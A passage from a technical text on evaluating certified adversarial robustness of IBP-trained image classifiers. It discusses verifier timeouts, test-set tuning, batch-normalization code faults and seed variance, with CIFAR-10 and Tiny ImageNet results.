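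The share can be much larger in other networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes six MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen submitted as a challenge for verifiers. The verifier that later won the competition had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks. In the table, the wide networks have twice as many filters per convolutional layer, and the last column is the highest robust accuracy consistent with the results.

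| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean | Certified | Timed out | Certified or timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
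| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The first two rows don't show whether a larger network helps or harms. The wide network's certified share is 5.8 points lower, but its timeout share is 7.8 points higher, so it could be the more robust of the two. A wider network takes longer to verify, so an equal time limit puts it at a disadvantage.

Attacking the images that timed out would narrow the range, since each successful attack proves that an image isn't robust. Difficult images can be either robust or not. For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 checks of varying difficulty, and the winning verifier proved robustness in 27, found counterexamples in 11 and left 22 unresolved.

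The choice between complete verifiers matters much less than the time limit. Mao, Balauca and Vechev found that two complete verifiers disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255 when run on the same CIFAR-10 networks. An incomplete verifier cannot replace a complete one at 2/255, where even CROWN-IBP certifies only 23.31% of the test images for the MTL-IBP network. Researchers can save time by lowering the time limit for the first round of comparisons. Kaulen and colleagues cut it from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, which reduced the total time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours, and still identified most of the same best networks.

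### Tuning on the test set

The common practice of tuning on test accuracy favours networks that happen to suit those particular test images. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 using a randomly chosen fifth of the training images, held out for tuning. Every method's trade-off between clean and certified test accuracy was strictly worse at 2/255 than after tuning on the test set, and worse almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these networks generalize.

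But holding out a fifth of the images leaves only 40,000 for training, and the paper describes no retraining on all 50,000. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of tuning on held-out images with the effect of training on less data. If IBP-trained networks gained 5 points per doubling of the data, as Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks did, the missing images alone would account for a loss of 1.6 points. Retraining with the chosen settings on the full training set would separate the two effects and give a first indication of how much IBP-trained networks depend on the amount of data.

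Tuning on the test set also makes published generalization gaps too small. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose 20 settings are equally good and their results differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the 20 will look about 0.9 points better than it is. That is negligible compared with the 31-point gap of Prach and Lampert's network, but not compared with a gap of 4 or 6 points.

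To make a diagnosis, the researcher should set aside some training images before the first run, tune only on those, and train every network on the rest.

### Faults in the code

Training code usually computes the means and variances for batch normalization from the current batch of images. Mao, Balauca and Vechev found two faults in how earlier certified-training code did this. When a batch was processed in several parts to save memory, the code normalized each part with its own statistics. The code also used statistics from the current batch for the clean loss but averages accumulated over earlier batches for the attack, so the two losses came from slightly different networks. Their own code computes the statistics once for each full batch.

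The first fault could distort the test of model size, because larger networks need more memory and are more likely to require split batches. A larger network might then do worse only because its statistics are noisier.

It's hard to tell how much these faults lowered accuracy. For IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The corrected code gave 93.18% with the same settings and 93.80% after further tuning, so tuning mattered more than the code here. But on a smaller, five-layer network, IBP reached 81.81% with the older code and 92.88% with the new code, using the same settings. For SABR and MTL-IBP, the difference was between 1 and 2 points. The two code bases may differ in more than batch normalization, and Mao, Balauca and Vechev consider it impossible to separate the effects cleanly.

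When Kaulen and colleagues retrained published settings in their own code, clean accuracy for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 came within 1 point of the published figures at both radii. It is still safest to run every comparison in one code base and to measure training and test accuracy with the same fixed batch statistics.

### Differences between runs

The certified accuracies that Mao, Balauca and Vechev report on CIFAR-10 have standard deviations between 0.09 and 0.68 points over three random seeds. They also note that earlier papers ran three seeds and published only the best result. When the standard deviation is 0.68, picking the best of three adds almost 0.6 points on average.

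An automated search has the same problem when it trains each setting only once. Kaulen and colleagues retrained their best CIFAR-10 settings for perturbation radius 2/255 with three seeds, and some were then worse than others on both clean and certified accuracy. None had been worse on both in the original search, where lucky runs had put those settings among the best.

With three runs per setting and a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.5 points. A researcher should therefore treat a change of less than 1 point as no change, and run more seeds if the diagnosis depends on a change that small.
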